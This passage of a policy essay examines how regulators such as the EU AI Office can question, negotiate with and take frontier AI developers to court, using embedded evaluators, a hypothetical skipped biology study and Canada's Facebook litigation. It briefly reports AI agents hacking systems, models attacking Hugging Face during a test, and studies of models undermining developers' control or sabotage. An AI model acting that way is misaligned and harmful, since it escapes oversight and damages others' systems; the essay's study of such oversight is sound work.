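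One set of requests concerned safety. According to Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy, the Commission asked developers how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, how they monitor models after release, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. The last question works well for a regulator with few specialists, because the evaluators have already found the weak points and the regulator only has to check whether the company fixed them.

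The other set concerned copyright and went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. This fits the policy described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, under which the office relies mainly on technical dialogue and keeps its formal powers for cases where cooperation fails. A compulsory question is a modest step up from an informal one on Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

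The Commission has said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Mondaq applies that number to the copyright requests alone, while other reports apply it to both sets. The Commission did not publish a list, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in October. The Commission was still reviewing the replies on October 11, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests do not mean that any company broke the law. They show that the office is willing to ask for information, but it will find it harder to notice when an answer is incomplete.

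### How many people read the answers?

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they count different things.

| Date | Number | Whom it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 85 | The whole office, with about 30 people working on the AI Act |
| Early 2026 | More than 125 | The whole office |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | The whole office, with more than 40 in its AI safety unit |
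| July 28, 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates models |
| July 31, 2026 | 38 | Additional staff to monitor AI companies |

The first figure comes from the European Business Review and the second from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The third comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, as reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan reported the fourth and AP the fifth.

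So roughly 36 to 40 specialists work on the most dangerous models, in an office of more than 140 people that also has other duties, such as supporting national authorities. The figure of 36 and Virkkunen's "over 40" probably describe the same unit, counted at different times or in different ways. AP presented the 38 people it reported as an expansion, but they may be the same team, since the number is close to the other two.

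In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Covering five frontier developers as closely would take 75 to 100 people, two or three times the size of the EU's unit. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Besides the money, recruitment is difficult because developers compete for the same researchers. The office had trouble filling senior posts, and appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser only in July.

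### Should the people who test models also enforce the rules?

A regulator that cannot hire enough specialists could use those of another public body. Britain and the United States already have government bodies that test AI models but don't enforce rules. One argument for separating testing from enforcement is that engineers may talk more openly to scientists who can't punish their employer. By May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, while the Commission was still holding meetings about it. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because the institute also had other advantages. It had been testing advanced models for years, and in early 2025 it employed over 150 people, five times as many as the EU had working on the AI Act.

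However, an evaluator without legal powers can test only what companies choose to show it. It also has a reason to be polite in its reports, because an offended company may not invite it back. Even a serious finding may have no consequences if nobody can act on it. The Commission has chosen to combine evaluation with enforcement, and is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

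A legislature could combine the advantages by letting the regulator compel access to a model and having the separate evaluator test it. The evaluator would share its test results with the regulator but keep its informal conversations with engineers confidential. The law would have to state this boundary in advance, so that engineers knew which remarks could end up in court. A regulator that cannot impose fines has less reason to separate the two jobs, because companies have less to fear from it. Even so, a company's improvements could be used against it, as when the Canadian regulators treated OpenAI's new privacy filter as evidence that its earlier practices had been unnecessary.

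*Licensed verifiers* would be private firms that a public authority approves to check developers' claims. Illinois's compulsory audits and California's planned registry of auditors are steps toward this. Developers would pay the firms, which could offer higher salaries than a government department can. But a verifier that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. To prevent this, the regulator could choose each developer's verifier, collect the fee itself, and withdraw the license of a firm that missed obvious problems. Even then, a license only shows that a firm met a standard, and AI safety does not yet have anything comparable to the accounting rules that financial auditors use, which have developed over many decades.

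### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their offices. No regulator forced them to, although both had signed a White House agreement promising independent assessments.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. METR can publish without prior approval, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of the model's architecture. METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees, according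 to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes a defined task for each of four organizations. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will look for problems during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviors such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research has six people and four months to investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's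 control over them.

The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI differ most in how the evaluators can use what employees tell them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Broadly like that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Selected models, data and tools for agreed questions |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages it | Freely with approved employees; OpenAI must be told before a substantive talk with anyone else |
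| Publishing what employees said | No special restriction announced | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable; Apollo can explain the effect |

OpenAI's rules on employees would seriously hamper an investigation. An engineer worried about a skipped test would have to accept that OpenAI would learn of the conversation before it properly began. Apollo could then publish the engineer's account only if OpenAI vouched for it or other evidence confirmed it, though Apollo could at least say that OpenAI had refused to vouch for it. A regulator should not let a company decide which of its employees' statements count, even though checking a rumor before publishing it makes some sense.

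In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticized the assessments' narrow scope and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but thought it broke this promise. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

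### What the public version left out

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what private access can add to the public record. For one review, the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

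In March 2026, METR also read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one of a revised report, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. A regulator could see from such an appendix where an expert's opinion had changed.

Suppose a company removes from its public report some examples of dangerous behavior that its monitoring missed. It may have a good reason, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But a regulator that could read only the public report would think the monitoring was better than it is. The regulator could negotiate in good faith for months over some other problem and never raise the monitoring.

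An evaluator that had read the missing examples could warn that they mattered without describing them, much as METR tries to indicate where its conclusions draw on nonpublic evidence. A regulator with information powers would then know that the examples existed and could demand them. It could also use an evaluator's public complaint about a redaction to decide what to request next.

For this to work, evaluators have to say when a redaction matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A regulator could require a similar statement in every published assessment and insist on the right to read the redacted parts in private.

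### Can an embedded evaluator stay independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no. He was writing in September, after Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators but before it announced the terms. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these METR staff. He also argued that METR was too small and that any authority it had over Anthropic would last only as long as Anthropic allowed.

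The terms that Anthropic announced a month later let METR publish criticism without prior approval, but they don't resolve the issue of authority. Anthropic gave up its veto voluntarily, and no law stops it from ending the arrangement. A statute could require large developers to host an evaluator chosen by the regulator and forbid them from dismissing it without the regulator's consent.

The EU's rules on independence are stricter than a ban on owning shares. Before the Commission appoints an expert to test a model, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with that or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the choice. These rules will be awkward to apply because few people understand frontier models. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, sits on the EU's scientific panel and is chief executive of Apollo Research, which is now working inside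 OpenAI. The Commission would have to weigh that connection before appointing him to test any company's model. If it rules out everyone with such connections, it will lose many of the people best able to recognize a misleading answer.

A sensible compromise would be to let experts with ties to the industry explain the evidence and leave the conclusion to people without such ties. The regulator would also need to limit how soon its investigators could take jobs at the companies they had investigated.

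### How much discretion should investigators have?

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that the government's own staff should work inside the companies, with wide discretion over what to examine and how to use their powers to gather information. He calls this *supervision*. Wills accepts that it is risky, because supervisors wield real power, at times with little oversight. He would therefore use it only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal is important enough to justify the risk of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

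Wills thinks frontier AI qualifies for supervision because no other approach can limit its dangers while preserving its benefits. A company that fills in a fixed reporting form knows in advance what the regulator will look at, whereas a supervisor can ask the follow-up questions that a quarterly summary leaves unanswered. Frontier developers are also few enough that a government could afford a team for each.

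But close supervision can lead to *capture*, in which officials come to serve the interests of the companies they oversee. This may happen because supervisors hope for a well-paid job, or simply because they spend every day with intelligent people who believe their product is safe. Capture is especially hard to detect in AI because there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is, whereas a bank supervisor's judgment can at least be compared with the bank's capital and losses. From outside, a supervisor who has grown too trusting would look much the same as one who has correctly concluded that there is nothing to worry about. The supervisor would also depend on the company's staff to explain the evidence, so the company would still know more than the regulator. Wills's third condition is therefore the most doubtful. It would be hard for 36 people to supervise the whole frontier industry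 this way, however much discretion they had.

A court backstop protects against a supervisor who demands too much, because the company can refuse and the dispute will go to a judge. But if the supervisor is too lenient, there is no dispute for a judge to hear. A regulator could reduce the risk of leniency by publishing its reasons whenever it closes an investigation, and by having staff who have never worked with the company reopen a random sample of closed files each year.

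## How would conciliation with an AI developer work?

Investigators can establish that a developer skipped a test, but the regulator still has to agree with the company on what happens next. Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the closest thing to a conciliation procedure in an existing AI law. It is three paragraphs long and sets no deadlines.

### What Article 93 provides

The article lets the European Commission ask a provider, the act's term for a company that puts a model on the market, to do any of the following:

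- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and EU representation, which are in Articles 53 and 54;
- reduce a systemic risk, if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Under the article, these are "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses one, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the act.

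Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may start a *structured dialogue* with the company. Because this step is optional, a company has little room to argue, as Mach Mining did against the EEOC, that the agency had not negotiated properly. If a company whose model poses a systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by its own decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behavior, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

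Article 93 does not suit a dispute over a skipped test very well. The duty to evaluate the riskiest models is in Article 55, which the first kind of request does not cover. The Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model itself before it could request a safety measure, unless it was ready to restrict the model or start a case for a fine. Binding commitments also cover only measures against systemic risk, so a promise to publish a missing copyright document would stay informal.

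It is also unclear how the European Commission would punish a broken commitment. Its procedural rules of July 2026 let it reopen a closed case if the company breaks a binding commitment, if it closed the case based on misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. But breaking a commitment is not expressly among the four grounds for a fine that the Future of Life Institute lists. The Commission might therefore have to prove the original violation, as Canada's privacy commissioner probably would if OpenAI broke its promises. A better statute would make breaking a commitment an offense in itself.

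A regulator that cannot issue orders would need the developer to give an undertaking to a court, so that a judge could punish a breach without hearing the original dispute.

### The AI Office's year of informal talks

The EU has already tried talks with AI developers before it could penalize them. Most duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year, the Commission expected providers to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. The office planned to continue these "technical compliance dialogues" after August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

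Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office was "very cooperative" in this period. In March 2026, however, an official complained that the largest companies were hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

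Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked for the training-data summaries that the act requires and found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They reviewed five summaries from other developers, mostly small open-source teams, and four passed. The big companies can hardly have lacked the resources, but they may have had a partial legal excuse, since the act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

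Staying out of talks with the AI Office for a year had mild consequences. Companies that did so received copyright questionnaires in August 2026, and one that ignored its questionnaire could expect a second request before it risked a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Talking to the Commission helped some companies avoid questions, but not all. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent its safety questions to every provider, because it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Commission about their models' hacking incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the AI Office then judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient and sent formal requests,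 according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the AI Office had negotiated a remedy in September, it would not have had a full list of the incidents.

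### Eight steps, and what the law should fix

A conciliation statute needs more detail than Article 93. The table sets out one possible procedure, which ends after 60 days if the company has not signed anything. The median EEOC conciliation takes 53 days, so 60 days is realistic. AI disputes may take longer, though, because they can depend on the results of an unfinished experiment, which job disputes rarely do.

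| Step | What the law should fix | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of concern (day 0) | It must name the duty, the evidence and the remedy the regulator has in mind | The company spends weeks asking what the case is about |
| Company's reply (by day 14) | A named executive must confirm that it is complete | The company sends a partial answer for which nobody is responsible |
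| Technical meetings (by day 35) | Both sides sign a note of agreed facts; offers are confidential, facts are not | Engineers say nothing useful, or the company later denies what they said |
| Draft remedy (by day 40) | The regulator writes the first draft | The company's draft becomes the starting point |
| Signed commitments (by day 60) | The signatory must have authority over the release | The person who signs cannot make the company keep the promise |
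| Verification (on dates in the commitment) | The regulator can inspect records and test the model | The regulator has to accept a letter saying that all is well |
| Publication (within 7 days of signature) | The full text appears, except for listed kinds of secret | Outsiders cannot judge the deal or notice a breach |
| Closure or referral | Talks fail if the company misses a deadline, rejects the final draft or breaks a commitment | The talks never officially fail, so the case never reaches a court |

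The deadlines would be controversial. When the Commission consulted on its procedural rules, the technology industry association CCIA Europe, in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), asked for stronger rights of defense. The final rules give a company at least 21 days, and up to 50 pages, to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. Fourteen days is reasonable for a statement of concern, which cannot lead directly to a penalty. The EU's rule on extensions is worth copying. A company must ask before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission considers whether the extra time would harm the investigation.

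EU law also has a useful example of a deadline for the regulator. After the scientific panel sends a qualified alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. A structured dialogue has no similar deadline and could continue for as long as both sides found it convenient.

Anyone who answers the Commission's preliminary findings must prove that they are authorized to act for the company and must use a certified electronic signature. But a lawyer can meet both conditions without having any influence over when a model ships. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) suggests who should sign instead. Providers that follow the code, which is a voluntary way to show that they comply with the act, assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The executive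 who owns the risk should sign the commitment, together with a member of the board or other body that oversees that risk. Someone from assurance, who checks the others' work, could later certify that the company has kept its commitment.

The statute's confidentiality rule should protect offers made in the talks but leave documents and test results usable in court. If the regulator could present a company's offer to withdraw a feature as an admission in court, the company would never make the offer. But if the rule also covered facts, a company could keep a damaging test result out of court by mentioning it in a meeting. The statute could also borrow an EU rule on trade secrets, under which the Commission may treat material as non-confidential if the company does not say in time which parts are secret and why.

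### A model released before its evaluation was finished

In October 2026, cash.ch reported that Virkkunen saw a clear danger that competition would push companies to release products they had not tested enough. Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will finish a study before each major release to find out whether the model helps untrained people plan dangerous work in biology. The study needs 300 volunteers, half using the model and half using only a search engine. When 80 volunteers have finished, a rival announces a new model, and the developer releases its own the next day. The developer points out that the volunteers who used the model have done no better than the others.

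The early result cannot rule out that the model doubles a person's chance of success. If about 15 percent of volunteers succeed in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 16 percentage points after 80 volunteers, compared with about 8 points after 300. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that decisions such as when to stop testing affect how safe a model is, but that nothing compels companies to disclose them as decisions.

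On March 2 the regulator sends the company a statement of concern that quotes the promise, and attaches the laboratory's dated log. The regulator asks the company to finish the study and to block help with certain laboratory methods in the meantime.

The company replies on March 14 that the study was "complete" for its purposes because the early results were reassuring. It adds that the law does not cover testing. That objection can be serious. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarizing a New York Times article, notes that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, it was unclear whether the Commission could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Here the objection is weak because the company has already released the model. Whether the objection is strong or weak, the statute should let the company raise it before a judge later,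 without stopping the 60-day period.

The two sides meet on March 23 and 30, with the laboratory's statistician present. They agree in writing that 80 of 300 volunteers had finished by the release date and that the study plan did not allow for stopping early. The company explains that the study needs six more weeks. It also reveals that few paying customers use the model for the laboratory methods in question, so a temporary block would cost it little. The regulator could not have learned this from the study's records, and knowing it makes a settlement much easier. The regulator sends a draft remedy on April 6.

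### A vague commitment and a verifiable one

The company's lawyers reply with a text of their own:

> We will complete our evaluation of biological risks as soon as reasonably practicable and will take appropriate steps in light of the results.

The regulator refuses it. On April 17, day 46, the company signs this version instead:

> By May 29, the laboratory will finish the study under the plan dated January 12, with all 300 volunteers, using the version of the model now on sale. It will send the full results to the regulator and the company at the same time. Until then, the model will refuse to help with the laboratory methods listed in the annex. If the results do not rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that the model raises the success rate by at least 10 percentage points, the refusals will stay in place until a changed version passes the same test. These terms also apply to any further-trained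 version of the model.

The table shows how an inspector would check each text on June 1.

| What the inspector asks | Vague version | Verifiable version |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company finished the evaluation? | It depends on what the company means by "our evaluation" | Count the volunteers in the laboratory's log |
| Is it late? | Arguable, since "reasonably practicable" has no date | Yes, if the results arrived after May 29 |
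| Did the laboratory test the right model? | The text doesn't say which version | Compare digital fingerprints of the tested model and the one on the company's servers |
| Is the temporary block working? | There isn't one | Send the public model requests about the listed methods |
| What follows from a bad result? | Whatever the company considers appropriate | The refusals stay |

With 300 volunteers, the last condition allows those who used the model to do at most about 2 percentage points better than the rest. The regulator and the company could reasonably have chosen a stricter or looser limit. But they had to choose it before they saw the results, since afterward the company would have known which limit it could pass.

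A commitment of this kind is useful only if the regulator can check it. Comparing fingerprints, for instance, requires access to the company's servers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several civil society groups warned EU leaders in November that the act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

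However, a company can comply with every word of a precise commitment and still defeat its purpose, for example by blocking the listed methods but answering the same questions in slightly different terms. The commitment should therefore open by stating its purpose, which a judge could use to interpret the rest.

The regulator publishes the commitment within a week but leaves out the annex, because its list of the most worrying methods could help someone misuse the model. Suppose the laboratory delivers the results on May 27, and the volunteers with the model did 1 point better than those without it. The regulator then lifts the restriction, publishes its reasons and closes the case. If the laboratory had not finished by May 29, the regulator could have taken the broken commitment to court on the next working day, without further talks.

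### Secret deals and powerful companies

Critics can fairly object that a regulator and a rich company might privately bargain away the public's protection. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, the Commission would not name the companies that had received its first formal requests, and its spokesman gave no details of its discussions with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, he said the requests were simple requests for information and that dialogue with all the companies was continuing.

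This is a good reason for discretion at the start, when a company may have done nothing wrong, but not for keeping a final agreement secret. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened the EU with retaliation in the summer of 2026 over an €890 million fine against Google. If settlement terms were secret, outsiders could not tell whether an official had accepted a weak promise because the evidence was thin or because a foreign government was angry.

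If a case began with a complaint from a business using the model, the Commission must let that business give its views before closing the case. A conciliation statute could extend this right to whistleblowers and outside evaluators, who are more likely than the regulator to notice that a draft remedy would not fix the problem.

Capture is harder to prevent, because a regulator would negotiate repeatedly with the same few developers. Martino Lena points out that companies' own criteria already partly determine what counts as compliance in the EU. A negotiated remedy could make this worse, because the first large company to settle would in effect write the template for everyone else. Publishing commitments and having the regulator write the first draft both help, but the regulator also needs the expertise to judge whether, for example, 300 volunteers are enough, or the company will choose the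 number.

### Delay and unequal treatment

A company that earns money from a disputed model has a reason to prolong talks. EU law prevents one form of this delay, in which a company keeps talking until the deadline for a fine passes. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but inviting the company to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, up to a total of ten.

But this rule protects only the fine, and the public may be using the model throughout the talks. A fixed end date addresses this more directly, provided nothing the company does can move it. The regulator should be able to prepare its court papers during the talks and file them on day 61. A tight limit could tempt the regulator to settle for too little as the deadline approaches, but less so if its papers were ready.

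The talks might also treat companies unequally. The Commission has promised "increased trust" to companies that sign the code of practice, and Christoph notes that the others can expect more requests for information. Meta has not signed, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Soares. It makes sense to request less information from a company that has already provided it, but it would be unfair to accept a weaker remedy from that company than from others for the same violation, or to reward it merely for attending meetings.

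The regulator could guard against this by comparing each new commitment with earlier ones and publicly explaining any differences. In the invented case, a small developer might get ten weeks instead of six to finish the study, because it has less money to recruit volunteers. It should still have to recruit all 300, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

### Violations that should go straight to court

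Conciliation depends on the regulator getting true answers. If the regulator responds to a lie by inviting the company to more talks, the company has lost nothing by lying. The European Commission can fine a company for a false answer. A regulator without that power should take a knowingly false statement to court and stop negotiating until the company has corrected it.

Honest mistakes need different treatment, particularly if companies do lose track of their own agents. A company that finds an error in its reply and reports it within a few days should be able to continue the talks. Otherwise it would have a reason to leave the error uncorrected and hope nobody noticed.

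Sixty days is also too long when severe harm could happen within days. The regulator should then ask a judge for interim relief at once and continue any technical discussions alongside the case. In such an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures without a judge, including keeping a model off the market, if it has preliminary evidence of a violation. To stop officials from calling every dispute an emergency, a statute could require them to state in writing what harm they expect, how soon, and on what evidence.

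The regulator should also go straight to court if a company destroys records, punishes an employee for talking to the regulator, or breaks a commitment it has signed. The seriousness of the original violation matters less than whether the regulator can still rely on what the company tells it. If the developer in the invented case had told the regulator that all 300 volunteers had finished, the regulator should have gone to court as soon as the laboratory's log showed that only 80 had.

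## How would a case go to court, and what could the judge order?

Suppose the developer with the unfinished biology study misses its deadline, and the regulator has its court papers ready. How useful those papers are depends on choices legislators made years earlier, such as who may file them and whether the judge must accept any of the regulator's findings. Canada's privacy commissioner has been in court with Facebook since 2020 over events of 2013 to 2015. But when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to court in August 2024 over X's training of its chatbot Grok, X gave way within days.

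### Who decides whether to sue?

If the regulator can sue in its own name, the officials who negotiate with the company also decide whether to go to court when talks fail. If an attorney general has to bring the case, the regulator must persuade another office first, and the company will take the threat less seriously. Britain's Race Relations Board had this problem until 1968.

An attorney general is still worth involving because the office already has trial lawyers and can add claims under other laws, whereas the EEOC needed years to build its own legal staff. The attorney general's second opinion also protects companies from a regulator too attached to its case. But most American attorneys general are elected politicians with many other cases, and they may welcome or avoid a fight with a famous company for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

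When the US Federal Trade Commission wants civil penalties, it normally notifies the Department of Justice, which has 45 days to take the case. If the department doesn't take it in that time, the commission may sue on its own. An AI statute could copy this sensible compromise and also require an attorney general who declines a case to explain why in writing.

Canada has a further condition that an AI statute should not copy. When someone else has made the complaint, the privacy commissioner needs that person's consent to go to court. Three members of Parliament signed the complaint against Facebook, but the commissioner had obtained consent from only one, so Facebook argued that the whole case was void. The Federal Court rejected this argument in *Canada (Privacy Commissioner) v. Facebook, Inc* (2023) because the commissioner could treat one text with three signatures as three complaints.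 If an AI statute had the same condition, a former engineer who complained about an AI company might refuse consent out of fear or because of a settlement with the company, and the regulator could not take the case to court.

### Does the judge start again?

In a *de novo* hearing, the judge decides the whole matter afresh and gives the regulator's report no special weight. On *review*, the judge considers only whether the regulator acted lawfully and reached a reasonable decision, even if the judge would have decided differently.

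In Canada, courts hear the federal privacy commissioner's cases de novo, but they review the decisions of British Columbia's commissioner, who can issue orders. In 2021, the British Columbia office ordered Clearview AI, the facial recognition company, to stop collecting British Columbians' photographs without consent. Hung (2026) reports in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information And Privacy Commissioner)* that the province's Court of Appeal upheld the order in February 2026. The court found it reasonable for the commissioner to conclude that photographs on social media were not "publicly available" in the legal sense.

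A regulator without order-making power will usually face a de novo hearing, because it has made no binding decision for a court to review. The company can then dispute every fact again. In the hypothetical complaint about the skipped cyberattack test, the regulator would have to prove that the framework called for a second test, that six weeks of training had changed the model enough to matter, and that nobody had run the test. If it has an 85 percent chance of proving each point, and the points are independent, its chance of winning is only about 61 percent.

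A legislature could reduce this disadvantage by letting the regulator's findings of fact stand unless the company disproves them. The judge would still decide what the law and the framework mean. In the example, the regulator's chance of winning would rise toward 85 percent. This presumption is fair only if the company had a proper opportunity to answer the findings earlier, which the 60-day procedure would give it. But a full de novo hearing has the advantage of answering much of Brito's objection to agency threats.

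In a civil case, a regulator would usually have to prove that its claim is more likely true than not. Whether it can do so depends heavily on how legislators write the duty. It would need documents to show that a company skipped a promised test, but to show that a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe, it would have to persuade a judge about the size of a danger that experts disagree about.

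Legislators cannot always prevent judges from reviewing a regulator's decisions. In 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a clause that shielded some decisions of the federal ethics commissioner from review, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Privative Clause*. The court held unanimously that the constitution guarantees a minimum check on the legality of every administrative decision. An advocacy group had brought the case because it thought the commissioner was wrong to clear Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, of breaking conflict-of-interest rules. So this kind of review may also help people who think a regulator has been too lenient with a company.

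### Eight years over a personality quiz

By 2013, outside companies had built 41 million apps that ran on Facebook. That November, Aleksandr Kogan, then a professor at Cambridge, added a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife". At the time, an app could ask for information about a user's friends as well as the user. Only 272 Canadians installed the quiz, but Facebook estimated it could have exposed the data of more than 600,000. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by selling data to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used it to target political messages.

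Newspapers reported the sale in December 2015. The commissioner received a complaint on March 19, 2018, found in April 2019 that Facebook had broken the law, and applied to the court in February 2020. The pandemic then delayed the hearing until March 2023.

Justice Michael Manson of the Federal Court dismissed the case a month later because he found himself in an "evidentiary vacuum". No expert had explained what Facebook could feasibly have done differently, and no user had testified about what they expected. The commissioner had not used his power to compel evidence from Facebook. His lawyers said the company would have refused or had nothing to offer. Manson replied that the commissioner could have contested a refusal. An AI regulator should therefore formally demand important records, even if it expects the company to resist, because a judge may count a failure to use that power against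 the regulator.

In *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Facebook, Inc* (2024), the Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Justice Donald Rennie, writing for all three judges, thought there was plenty of evidence. Facebook relied on terms of service of about 4,500 words and a data policy of about 9,100, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told US senators that most people probably did not read all of them. Facebook checked that each app's link to a privacy policy worked, but not what the policy contained. It also let Kogan's quiz keep collecting friends' data for another year after he asked for extra data, a request Facebook's own witness called a "red flag".

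The two courts drew different conclusions from an internal presentation showing that 46 percent of app developers had not looked at Facebook's rules since launching their apps. Manson gave this little weight because the developers might have read the rules before launch, while Rennie counted it against Facebook. Rennie was also unimpressed by Facebook's figure of 6 million enforcement actions against apps, because the company had not disclosed what the actions were for.

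The appeal judges also disagreed with Manson about whether the case needed expert evidence. The legal question was whether a reasonable person would have understood what they were agreeing to, and a judge can answer that without a specialist. Rennie contrasted this with cases about doctors' standards or the safe design of products, where a court needs expert evidence. An AI regulator would face both kinds of question. A judge can read a safety framework and decide what the company promised, but will need expert evidence to decide whether a safeguard against bioweapons was good enough.

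Facebook also relied on a 2010 letter in which the commissioner, after an earlier investigation, wrote that Facebook had "satisfied its commitments" on outside apps. Facebook argued that the commissioner could not now condemn the same system. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected the argument because the letter had also asked for further improvement, technology had changed, and the court owed no deference to the commissioner's views. But Rennie warned officials against categorical statements about fast-moving technology. A regulator that closes a case against an AI developer should state which model and which evidence it considered, or the company may use the closing letter to defend a later model.

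The commissioner won the appeal but did not get the orders he had asked for, which would have made Facebook obtain proper consent and monitor apps under the court's supervision. Facebook argued that it had changed its practices so much that the request was out of date. The judges declared that Facebook had broken the law between 2013 and 2015, but thought they lacked the evidence to decide what it should do a decade later. They gave the two sides 90 days to report whether they could agree on an order.

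The appeal court suspended its decision in December 2024 while Facebook sought to appeal, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*. The Supreme Court heard the case on March 19, 2026, eight years after the complaint. Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court* explains that the court has to decide what counts as meaningful consent and how closely a company must monitor others to whom it gives data. The judges reserved their decision and had not published it by early December 2026.

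### Four weeks over Grok

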